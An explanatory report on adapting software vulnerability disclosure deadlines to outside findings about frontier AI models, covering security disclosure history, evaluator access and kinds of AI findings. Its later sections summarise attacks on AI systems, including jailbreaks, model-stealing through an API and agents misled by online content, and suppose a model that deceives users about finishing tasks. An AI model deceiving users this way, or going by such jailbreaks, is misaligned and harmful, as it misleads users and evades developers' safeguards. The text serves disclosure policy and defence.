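# Disclosure deadlines from software security as a rule for publishing outside findings on frontier AI models

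## What a disclosure deadline is, and which AI findings it might govern

A disclosure deadline is a publication date that a security researcher sets when reporting a software flaw to the software's maker. The researcher keeps the details private until then. The company can ask for more time, but it cannot veto publication. Such deadlines are one form of coordinated disclosure, the wider practice of telling the maker privately before telling the public. Security agencies from countries including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands recommended this practice in July 2026, when they co-signed CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Outsiders who examine advanced AI models must also decide whom to tell about their findings and when, but they have far less established practice to guide them.

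### Vulnerabilities, patches and the confidential period

All large programs contain mistakes, and most of these only annoy people. A mistake is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it, for instance to read someone's messages or take over a machine. The person who discovers it (the finder) often has no connection with the company that makes the software (the vendor). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between finders and vendors. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, says that vendors "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities" in their own products. A vulnerability can also lie outside the code. CERT/CC reproduces definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, that include weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls.

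Vendors usually repair a flaw with a patch, a corrected piece of code that they release and users install, possibly weeks later. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the time between release and installation the patch gap. Users are at risk during this gap because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. AI tools now make that comparison so fast that Silvanovich treats the delay between a patch and the first possible attack as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

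The confidential period, or embargo, runs from the private report to publication. During it, the finder and the vendor know about the flaw, but the people who run the software usually do not. CERT/CC describes the whole process as a loop in which whoever knows of the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and whom to inform next, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. A deadline settles part of this in advance by fixing the day the public is told.

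### One flaw from report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image, sent to a phone, lets the sender read the owner's private messages.

On day 0 the researcher privately sends the vendor a report that describes the flaw, gives the steps to reproduce it, and sets day 90 as the publication date. The public may learn about the report soon afterward, but without details an attacker could use. In July 2025 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

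The vendor's engineers reproduce the attack, find its cause, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing else. They release it on day 47. Phones that update automatically get the patch within days, and the rest take weeks or never get it. On day 90 the researcher publishes the technical details. By then most owners have the patch. Other vendors can now check whether their own products contain the same mistake, and customers can judge how well this vendor handled it.

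Finders differ on whether an early patch should change the publication date. Under the policy Project Zero followed until November 2026, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, thirty days later. Under its present policy, it publishes the details on day 90 whatever the vendor has done.

If the vendor has released no fix by day 90, the researcher publishes anyway, and phone owners are exposed to a flaw that any attacker can read about. Nobody wants this outcome, but the prospect of it gives the vendor a reason to finish on time. Vendors that can count on an extension whenever they ask have no need to treat the date as binding.

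### Three rules for publication

A finder can publish at once, wait until the vendor agrees, or wait until a fixed date, and each choice gives the vendor a different reason to act.

Security researchers use "full disclosure" to mean publishing every detail of a flaw immediately. This stops the vendor from hiding the flaw and gives the vendor a strong reason to fix it quickly, but attackers get the details on the same day as the vendor's engineers. However fast the vendor works, its users are in danger until they receive a patch.

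Under publication by consent, the finder stays silent until the vendor agrees to publication. A careful vendor can take as long as a hard repair needs, and nobody publishes an attack while users have no defence. But the vendor has a reason to delay, because a repair takes engineers away from other work and putting it off does the vendor no visible harm while customers don't know about the flaw. The trade publication TechTarget lists a similar rule, under which the finder may not publish until the vendor has fixed the flaw. The vendor still controls the date under that rule, because it decides when to do the work. The two sides may also disagree about whether the repair is complete. Silvanovich, who writes for Project Zero, says the team often had to go back to a vendor several times over a single report to settle that point.

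When the disclosure date is fixed, each week of delay leaves the vendor less time to finish a patch, and a vendor that misses the date is publicly embarrassed. It can avoid this by finishing in time, which is what the finder wanted from the start. Willis (2020), looking back on the first five years of Project Zero's deadlines, named faster patch development as their one primary goal.

Silvanovich reports that some of the vendors Project Zero consulted in 2026 warned that an overly aggressive deadline would lead engineers to fix flaws that had deadlines before worse flaws that did not. They also feared that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. A longer confidential period addresses the concern that vendors will give up, but it does less to prevent misplaced priorities, which can arise whenever only some reports have deadlines.

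Much of the case for setting a disclosure deadline, rather than waiting for the vendor's consent, rests on rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw during the confidential period. If nobody else could find it, keeping it secret would protect users, and a vendor's delay would do them little harm. But other people, including criminals, do rediscover software flaws, and Silvanovich argues that AI tools have made this more likely. She concludes that the deadline should not depend on a flaw's severity, which affects how much damage an attacker can do but not whether the attacker finds the flaw.

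### Findings about frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few developers build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in an AI system as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of some policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a model that gives harmful medical advice to a sincere patient has a flaw. A model also has a flaw if a jailbreak works on it, meaning a prompt gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. This kind of flaw is close to an ordinary software vulnerability because an attacker can use it.

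Something like coordinated disclosure already exists for flaws in released models, but it is untidy. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that 9 allowed public disclosure. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed or which one applied to their case.

Outsiders can also learn things that are not flaws in any system, such as how capable a model is, how fast a developer's research is moving, or that a company's public account of a risk leaves out something important. Here, "finding" means anything an outsider has learned about an AI model or its developer that bears on safety. The broad definition matters because a software deadline allows time for a repair, and many findings, such as the discovery that research has sped up, have no repair. A period of silence about such a finding needs some other justification,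 such as giving the developer time to correct errors, and if there is none, the right length may be zero.

### Why unreleased models raise the question most sharply

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, even without the developer's approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it did without company involvement. Researchers who doubt the results can test the same models themselves.

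A developer's staff may use an unreleased model every day, whether the developer is preparing it for release or keeping it for internal work, but the public has no access to it. Customers cannot complain about its behaviour and independent scientists cannot probe it. The public can learn about it only from the developer, a leak, or an outside evaluator, an organisation that the developer lets in to test its models or review its safety evidence. So far the information has come mainly from developers, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They also described a comparison that required inside access. METR had read both the public and the private version of an Anthropic risk report, and it judged that the public one understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating.

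Few outsiders have this kind of access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access early that year to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members.

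The argument from rediscovery is weaker for unreleased models. If a software vendor delays acting on a flaw for too long, there is a fair chance that someone else will find and disclose it. But hardly anyone outside the company can find a flaw in an unreleased model, unless a released model shares it. If the few outsiders with access cannot publish, the public may not learn of the flaw until the model is released, and perhaps not even then. The usual reason for secrecy is also weaker, because outside attackers cannot exploit a model they cannot reach. Describing its flaws therefore endangers fewer people, at least until someone releases or steals the model.

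The finder's bargaining position is also worse. A researcher who studies a phone can buy one and has no obligations to the vendor, but an evaluator needs the developer to grant access and will want access again next year. The evaluator can hardly announce a publication date on day 0, after the developer has granted access on other terms, so any date has to be part of the access agreement.

Developers have reasons for confidentiality other than avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some of the information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Commercial secrets probably lose their sensitivity sooner. A training method that gives one company a lead this spring may be common knowledge a year later, so an expiry date on confidentiality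 would do the company little harm. Instructions that help someone build a weapon may still be as dangerous after a year. An expiry date is therefore much easier to defend for commercial secrets than for dangerous ones, but a single document can contain both.

Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict should not stay private permanently. No settled method exists for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so a verdict depends on hard scientific judgements, and outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. They can then also tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from the verdict alone. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property.

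Current practice falls between these positions. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero, but it can hold a redaction right, the power to remove parts of a text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used this right on most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such confidentiality ordinarily lasts until the developer agrees to lift it. Could it instead expire on a set date?

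Software security has more than a decade of experience with fixed dates. To carry the idea over to AI, the people who write a publication rule have to settle the following matters, in this order:

1. What kind of finding the rule covers, since a jailbreak, a dangerous capability and a misleading public statement may need different treatment and some findings may not suit a deadline at all.
2. Who receives the private report, and which event starts the clock.
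3. How long the confidential period lasts.
4. What justifies an extension, and what justifies publishing early.
5. For an unreleased model, what the evaluator and the developer agree before testing begins, including any veto or redaction right.
6. What the finder publishes when the date arrives: a verdict, the evidence for it, or enough detail for a stranger to repeat the attack.
7. How people outside the arrangement can check that the finder and the developer kept to it.

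## How security researchers came to fix the publication date in advance

In 2000, fourteen years before Google set up Project Zero, CERT/CC adopted a fixed publication date. By then researchers had tried reporting privately with no deadline and publishing everything immediately. Both had gone badly enough that people on each side wanted written rules.

### Private reports and public lists

O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* recounts that CERT/CC began in 1988, with federal funding, after the first major virus outbreak on the internet. People who found a flaw could then report it to the vendor directly or through CERT/CC. Many researchers came to suspect that reports sent through CERT/CC went no further than the vendor. Russ Cooper, who published his own disclosure policy on the NTBugtraq site, described the suspicion in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software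 Flaws*: "CERT knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor."

Corey Cohen of CERT/CC's technical staff said in the same article that the centre had limited money and people, so it had mostly announced flaws that affected many users and passed over those in less common software. The researchers were right that some flaws never became public, but this doesn't show that CERT/CC was protecting vendors.

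Other researchers went straight to the public, posting descriptions of flaws on Bugtraq, an email list about software flaws. They often included exploits, meaning working code that uses a flaw to attack a system. The company SecurityFocus published exploits while it was still trying to reach the vendor. Its chief technology officer, Elias Levy, argued that a description alone was too easy to dismiss. He told Government Technology that many vendors would call a flaw "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote the code. Levy named no vendors, and his company's service depended on publishing this material.

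Microsoft tried to draw researchers back to private reporting by offering credit. It named them in its security advisories only if they had reported the flaw to Microsoft first. Levy doubted that this would persuade many researchers.

### Two written rules in 2000

Vendors complained in turn that researchers published flaws without warning them. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy had heard vendors protest that "we were never given a chance" or appeal to an unwritten standard of advance notice, and responded by writing a standard down. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) was posted to Bugtraq on 12 June 2000. It was a personal promise about future disclosures, and others were free to copy the policy.

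The first version of Rain Forest Puppy's disclosure policy allowed two days for initial contact and five more before disclosure. After more than 400 suggestions, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) replaced this with five working days, counted on the finder's calendar. The vendor had to reply within that time, not fix the flaw, and then send a status update at least every five working days. The finder could publish if the vendor went silent, but was otherwise supposed to allow whatever time the repair needed, "within fair reason".

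RFPolicy therefore dealt with vendors that ignored reports, but it did much less about vendors that replied politely and worked slowly. It also depended on the finder being free to stop cooperating. Rain Forest Puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that "you don't have *anything* technically", since nothing obliged the finder to wait.

CERT/CC's rule followed that autumn and set a publication date. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would still not publish exploits, because in its experience many more people used them for attacks than benefited from them.

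CERT/CC (2000) explained that it published unpatched flaws because researchers who saw no orderly route to publication often felt they had to go public on their own to force the vendor to act, sometimes with working exploits. It said that 45 days was already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and that a shorter period would not realistically help. The centre would publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It would also negotiate other dates with vendors when necessary, so the 45 days were a flexible default. A vendor that disputed the centre's assessment could have its own account published too.

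The new 45-day rule struck some as harsh and others as lax. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported it as a demand on software companies. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, objected that waiting helped criminals, "because the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period.

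### Microsoft's case against "information anarchy"

In the year after CERT/CC's announcement, five computer worms (programs that spread themselves between machines) did billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, laid part of the blame on researchers. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack without regard for who might use them.

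As evidence, he noted that all five worms used flaws for which someone had published such instructions, and that some of them reused the published code down to the file names. He then responded to the usual defences of publication. He wrote that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install a patch, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publication hadn't frightened users into protecting themselves, since patches had existed before the worms appeared, in some cases for a year, and few people had installed them.

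This last point weakens the essay as an argument against disclosure deadlines. If the vendors had already released patches, giving them more time before disclosure would not have stopped the worms. Culp had a good case against publishing ready-made attack code while many machines remain unpatched, but that concerns what a finder publishes rather than when, and CERT/CC had already decided to leave exploits out. On timing, he said only that finders should work with the vendor while it develops a patch. He did not say what they should do if the vendor never releases one. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* complained that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes and asking researchers to report problems to it privately and trust it to fix them promptly.

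Vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure". To most of them, this meant that someone who found a flaw told only the vendor until the vendor issued a patch.

### Google, Microsoft and the Zero Day Initiative in 2010

The argument resumed in the summer of 2010, after a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Attackers then used the flaw against more than 10,000 machines, according to Microsoft figures in eWeek's *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*. It is unknown how many of those attacks would have happened anyway, but the case suggests that very short notice is risky. Some researchers took Ormandy's side. An anonymous group called itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective, borrowing the initials of Microsoft's response centre, and promised to publish its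 findings in full.

In July 2010, Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* proposed a middle course. It suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Finders would set a deadline based on how hard the flaw was to fix, and shorten it if criminals already knew of the flaw. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder would publish an analysis along with any steps users could take to protect themselves. Google's security staff also disliked the word "responsible", because it implied that anyone who chose another method was irresponsible, even when a vendor had left a flaw open for a very long time.

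In a September update, Google shifted its emphasis to users. It described the 60 days as a limit on how long they should go without knowing about a critical flaw they could protect themselves from, for example by switching off the affected service, and said the limit was not a punishment for slow vendors. This separate argument for a deadline holds even if the date does not hurry the vendor. For AI findings that have no fix, it is also easier to apply than the argument that deadlines hurry vendors, provided that someone outside the developer could act on the information.

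In July 2010, Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), written by Katie Moussouris, described the new term as "a renaming of Responsible Disclosure", but the policy now allowed the finder and the vendor to release details before a patch was ready if attacks had begun. Otherwise the two sides were to "try to agree" on a timeframe, and Microsoft asked finders to be flexible when repairs ran late. Moussouris explained that most of the time needed for a repair went into checking that it broke nothing else, because an update that failed in even 1% of tests could affect millions of customers.

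In 2010, "coordinated disclosure" had a narrower meaning than it has now. It meant, in effect, that the vendor decided when a finding was published. Google Project Zero (2019) still used the term that way when explaining why it had chosen a different model. Using the term in a publication rule for AI findings is therefore not enough to establish who picks the date.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), then part of the security company TippingPoint, set a deadline next. ZDI buys unpublished flaws from researchers and reports them to the vendors. It had always waited for a patch before publishing, but from 4 August 2010 it gave vendors six months to release one, including for flaws it had already reported. SC Media's *ZDI bug bounty program imposes fix deadline for vendors* (2010) describes the terms. If a vendor missed the deadline without a valid reason, ZDI would publish an advisory with limited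 details and possible defences. If ZDI granted more time, it planned to publish its correspondence with the vendor once the patch was out, so that outsiders could see why.

### The evidence that vendors stalled

All of these deadlines were based on the assumption that vendors took longer than necessary to fix flaws when nobody set a date. In its 2010 post, Google accused vendors of invoking responsible disclosure to put off repairs "indefinitely, sometimes for years", but did not name any vendor or flaw.

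ZDI had better evidence, since it logged the date of every report. When it announced its deadline, 122 flaws on its public list were still unpatched. According to Aaron Portnoy, who managed its research, 31 of them were high-risk and had been reported more than a year earlier. IBM had had one report for 1,156 days. The dates don't show why the vendors took so long. A vendor may leave a flaw unpatched for three years because it doesn't care, because the repair is hard, or because it doubts that the flaw is serious. Rick Howard of iDefense, which ran the other major programme for buying flaws, told SC Media that in his team's experience most big vendors were "responsive" and had "good teams."

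A better test is whether vendors fixed flaws faster once they had a deadline, which they could hardly have done if they had already been working as fast as possible. McQueen, Wright and Wellman, of Idaho National Laboratory, ran this test on ZDI's records in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (2011). They compared 56 flaws that ZDI acquired over 87 days, starting about nine months before the deadline took effect, with 81 that it acquired in the first 87 days under the deadline. The share that took longer than six months to fix fell from 52% to 26%. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand such comparisons.

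The drawback was that ZDI published more flaws without a patch, twelve from the later group compared with one from the earlier group. McQueen and colleagues also followed the reports that vendors already had when ZDI announced the deadline. ZDI eventually published 29 of those without a patch, 16 of them within days of the deadline in February 2011. Dark Reading's *Zero Day Initiative* quotes HD Moore of Rapid7, a security company with its own deadline, as saying that a large company had published details of unpatched flaws "and the world didn't end".

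The comparison strongly suggests that vendors could have worked faster, at least on the flaws ZDI sent them. It doesn't show where the extra effort came from. A vendor might have hired more engineers, or it might have moved ZDI's reports to the front of the queue and let others wait. Google Project Zero later acknowledged that some vendors had prioritized its reports at the expense of those without a deadline. The study also doesn't distinguish bad faith from neglect, but this may not matter much to someone writing a rule, since a deadline puts pressure on a vendor in either case.

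Google also had a long record, but published only a summary of it. Google Project Zero reports that Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some flaws were never fixed. The team was justifying its own policy, but its account is consistent with ZDI's dated records.

### Project Zero and the dispute of January 2015

Google founded Project Zero in July 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. This was longer than Google had proposed in 2010 but shorter than the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative allowed by January 2015. In a notice attached to each report, Project Zero warned that the report would "automatically become visible to the public" if 90 days passed without "a broadly available patch" (quoted in The Register, 2015).

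Microsoft missed Project Zero's 90-day deadline twice within two weeks. In the first case, Project Zero reported on 30 September 2014 that a program already running on a Windows 8.1 machine could impersonate a more privileged one and gain more control. The deadline passed on 30 December, and the report became public with a working demonstration of the attack. Microsoft released its patch on 13 January.

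The second case caused the bigger row. Microsoft had planned to fix another Windows flaw in February and asked for an extension, which Google refused. Microsoft then moved the fix up to its regular monthly release on 13 January and asked for two more days, as Security Affairs reported. Google refused again and published the flaw on 11 January.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's response centre, answered publicly that day. He wrote that the decision "feels less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might be the ones to suffer. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) also quotes his broader objection that publishing flaws before users can protect themselves puts undue pressure on an already complicated technical environment. Microsoft had already finished the patch and set a release date, so publishing on 11 January could not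 make it arrive sooner, but it gave anyone who wanted to attack Windows users two days to act before the patch came out.

In a post the following month, Google replied that attackers often had the information already. It argued that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, so a flaw that its researchers find in a major product is "often already known by advanced and stealthy actors". Project Zero had repeatedly reported flaws that turned out to be in use by real attackers. But Google gave no figure for how many flaws were already known, and Project Zero concedes that it can't know for sure when an attacker has found a given flaw first.

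Even if Google was right about skilled attackers, unskilled ones might still learn something from the publication. Project Zero answers that a typical report covers only one of the several flaws an attack requires, and that anyone able to supply the others could probably have managed without the report. The flaw published in December fits this description, since an attacker had to be able to log on to the machine before exploiting it. But Google supplied its demonstration as a ready-to-run program, which fits the argument less well. Project Zero also states that attackers reuse reports of unpatched flaws about as often as reports of patched ones, but it has not published the rates.

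The best explanation for Google's refusal to give Microsoft two more days is that it was protecting its other deadlines. An extension for Microsoft would have invited the same request from every other vendor. Google wrote that deadlines appeared to work "especially when enforced consistently". That is a respectable reason, but enforcing deadlines this way means the users of one product bear a small risk for the sake of everybody else.

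Outside opinion was divided. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft no longer publishes advance notifications for its Patch Tuesdays* (2015) accepted that vendors need the threat of publication but still wondered why Google couldn't have waited. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos pointed out that Google's patches for Android, its own phone software, often took months or years to reach people's phones, if they arrived at all. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) had little sympathy for Microsoft, arguing that the company had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier. Microsoft could do so because security firms depended on it for business and technical help, and it didn't have to ask them to drop its critics. AI developers that choose who may test their unreleased models have a similar influence over evaluators.

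In February 2015 Google relaxed its deadline policy. If a vendor said before day 90 that it would release a patch on a specific day within the next 14, Project Zero would wait for it. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday would move to the next working day. The new grace period would have covered the flaw published on 11 January. The December flaw is less clear, because Microsoft's patch came 14 days after publication but 105 calendar days after the report, one more than the 90 plus 14. Google kept the 90-day deadline and applied it to flaws found by the rest of its security researchers.

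### From 90 days to 90+30

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published a flaw's details on day 90 or when the vendor fixed it, whichever came first. If a vendor fixed a flaw quickly, the details came out early, and its customers had little time to install the patch first. Individual researchers also decided when a flaw counted as fixed, which some vendors found unpredictable. Willis also saw a problem with hurried patches that were "papering over the cracks" and that attackers could get around with small changes.

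In 2020 the team therefore tried waiting the full 90 days to publish the details, even when the vendor patched sooner, unless both sides agreed to an earlier date. A vendor that patched on day 20 had 70 days left to look for related mistakes and get the patch onto people's machines, so vendors that worried about unpatched customers had a reason to patch quickly.

When Willis reviewed the trial in April 2021, he saw no significant change in how quickly vendors developed patches, and vendors still complained that details appeared before most users had updated. He concluded that they had not clearly understood that the rule included time for installation, because the rule only implied it. The new rule, called "90+30", explicitly set aside 90 days for vendors to develop a patch and another 30 days for users to install it.

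If a vendor releases a patch by day 90, the details are published 30 days after the release. In Project Zero's examples, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the details are published on day 90. If the vendor releases a patch during a grace period, the details are published on day 120 regardless of the exact day, so a later patch leaves users less time to install it. For example, a patch on day 100 leaves them 20 days.

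| When the vendor releases the patch | Details published, 2015–2019 | Details published, 2020 | Details published, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | About day 47 | Day 90 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | About day 83 | Day 90 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 100 or soon after | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Not by day 90, and no grace period | Day 90 or soon after | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Under both the 2020 and 2021 rules, the details of a bug patched on day 60 were published on day 90. The 2021 rule gave users less time than the 2020 rule had to install patches finished before day 60, and more time to install those finished later. The 2020 trial had rewarded faster vendors with more installation time, but the 2021 rule gave every vendor that met the deadline the same 30 days. Missing the deadline still carried a sharp penalty. If a vendor released a patch on day 90, the details stayed private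 until day 120, but if it had no patch and no grace period, they were published on day 90.

Willis called 90+30 "a slight regression" for anyone who wanted technical details quickly, and he listed what defenders would lose by waiting, including the chance to test whether a patch really worked. He accepted this partly to quiet the argument over whether details help attackers or defenders more, which was seriously hindering work with vendors. He also chose a limit that most vendors could already meet and planned to tighten it gradually, probably to 84+28 in 2022. But Project Zero still had 90+30 in July 2025, when Willis added the trial of early public notice.

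## Sort the finding: which kinds suit a deadline

Project Zero could hold vendors to a 90-day deadline because of the kind of finding it reported. A software flaw is usually discrete, so the finder can show the attack working and both sides know what the vendor has to repair. The vendor controls the code and can normally fix it within weeks. When the details are published, the public can respond by installing the patch or switching off the affected service.

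Findings about AI models often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. If the finder and the developer disagree about whether a flaw exists, they can't agree on what should happen before the deadline. If the flaw can't be fixed in the time allowed, waiting for a fix only delays publication. If the public can't act on the finding, publishing it may mainly help attackers.

| Finding | What confidentiality protects | Who gains from delay | Is there a fix to wait for? |
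|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug in the product around the model | Users, until the developer repairs it | Users, while the developer works on it | Usually, within weeks or months |
| Jailbreak that works on many developers' models | Possible victims of misuse, if the method is new | Those victims, and the developers | A block on the reported prompt, but rarely a lasting cure |
| Tendency of the model, such as deceiving users | Little, unless an attacker can trigger it | Mainly the developer | Perhaps retraining, with uncertain results |
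| Measured dangerous capability | Methods that would help someone misuse it | The public, if the developer is building safeguards | No repair, but safeguards are possible |
| Evidence that a safety claim is wrong | The accuracy of the finding, and any secrets in the evidence | The developer | No, though the developer can correct its claim |

### Security bugs in the product around the model

Besides the model, an online chatbot has user accounts, stored conversations and an API through which other programs send requests to the model. Bugs in these other parts are similar to the flaws that Project Zero reports, so a disclosure deadline suits them with little change.

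*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers of OpenAI and Google could recover one layer of a secret model through its API. According to the paper's blog version (2024), the team had a working attack in November 2023. In December it notified every service it knew to be vulnerable and allowed the standard 90 days. Google changed its API at the end of that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published later that month. The changes made the attack much more expensive but didn't rule it out. Developers such as Anthropic had never offered the API option that the attack needed, so their customers couldn't carry it out.

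The timing fits the idea that a deadline makes developers act faster, though one case can't show what Google and OpenAI would have done without one. The weakness would not have stayed secret much longer anyway. Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers found it at about the same time, and argue that it existed whether or not anyone reported it.

The team permanently withheld one result, the sizes of two OpenAI models, by agreement with the company. A patch can't make a commercial secret like a model's size safe to reveal, so the end of the 90 days was not a reason to publish it.

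*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a bug that affected many companies. Someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic could often work out what the user was discussing with a chatbot. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act or never answered. The researchers published in November, about five months after their first reports.

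The providers that did nothing had a known, partial defence available. OpenAI and Microsoft used one that the internet company Cloudflare had already adopted against an earlier attack of this type. On one model hosted by Microsoft, it lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect, but the researchers thought this probably removed the practical risk under current techniques. Customers of the remaining providers were no safer in November than in June, but they could now avoid discussing sensitive matters on those services. If the researchers had waited for all 28 providers, they might never have published.

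*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) followed the software model even more closely. It describes flaws in three systems that AI agents use to buy and sell things. The researchers notified all three makers on 6 July 2026 and set 4 October, 90 days later, as the date for releasing everything. In the meantime they published the paper without the flaws' exact location in the code or any working attack. Google declined the reports under its reward programme for open-source software, and the other two makers had not responded when the paper came out. If publication had required the makers' consent, the researchers would have had no clear way to proceed.

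### Jailbreaks that work on many developers' models

Publishing a new jailbreak gives attackers working instructions, just as publishing a software exploit does. Confidentiality protects the people those attackers might harm, most of whom may never have used the model. But no single developer can end the danger. A finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to report it to each one separately, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and an attacker needs only one of those models to remain vulnerable.

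CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks much as it handles software flaws. In one of its notes, Cullen records that OpenAI learned of a ChatGPT jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and "has mitigated this vulnerability". CERT/CC updated OpenAI's entry on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification, the length of its standard confidential period.

A second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025), covered jailbreaks that worked on several developers' services. In a statement attached to the note, CERT/CC quotes DeepSeek as promising to continue improving its model's security. A finder can't check on a given date whether a company has kept such a promise.

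Some finders get little response from developers. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes jailbreaks that the research team reported to Anthropic in April 2026, then to Anthropic again, OpenAI and Google on 20 May. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and passed the report on. Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback. The team published in September, describing findings of this sort as "inherently complex to fix".

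*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on complexity. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tried 1,500 combinations of mostly known jailbreak techniques on leading models from four developers. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got a model to comply with at least 75% of harmful test requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of the 1,000 combinations assembled at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500, including the 500 chosen by an expert, was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

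Developers can therefore do a lot about jailbreaks, at least the common ones. But Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Another developer could probably catch up faster because the main defences are now public. Even so, a 90-day deadline is better suited to blocking one reported prompt, which takes less work than catching up.

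Confidentiality achieves less when the method is already well known. *ADVERSA* (2026) got models to produce forbidden output using approaches that other papers had already described. The researcher notified none of the developers before publishing in March 2026, reasoning that there was no new vulnerability to report, but withheld the exact prompts. It was reasonable not to delay publication, since attackers could already read about the approach. Even so, a private report would have taken little effort and might have led a developer to block the prompts that worked.

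### Tendencies of the model

Suppose an outsider discovers that a model sometimes deceives its users about whether it has completed a task. The behaviour can harm users without any attacker. If users knew about it, they could check the model's work or stop using it for important tasks. Keeping the finding secret does little to protect them, and a delay mainly benefits the developer. This changes if someone can trigger the deception on purpose, because the details would then help an attacker.

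It can also be hard to establish that a flaw exists. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss some messages, so the vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one miss. Even thousands of misses may only require an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. Likewise, a finder would need to show how often the deceptive model deceives people and under what conditions, since one false statement could be an ordinary error.

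Companies may also disagree about whose flaw it is. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports an attack that exploits false information generated by models and the tendency of AI agents to trust what they find online. GitHub, which hosts software projects, replied to the researchers on 4 February 2026 that this was not a vulnerability in its site and fell outside its reward programme. Google replied on 22 April that it had filed a bug and that a product team would decide whether a fix was required. Each company's position is understandable, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that doesn't accept that it has anything to fix.

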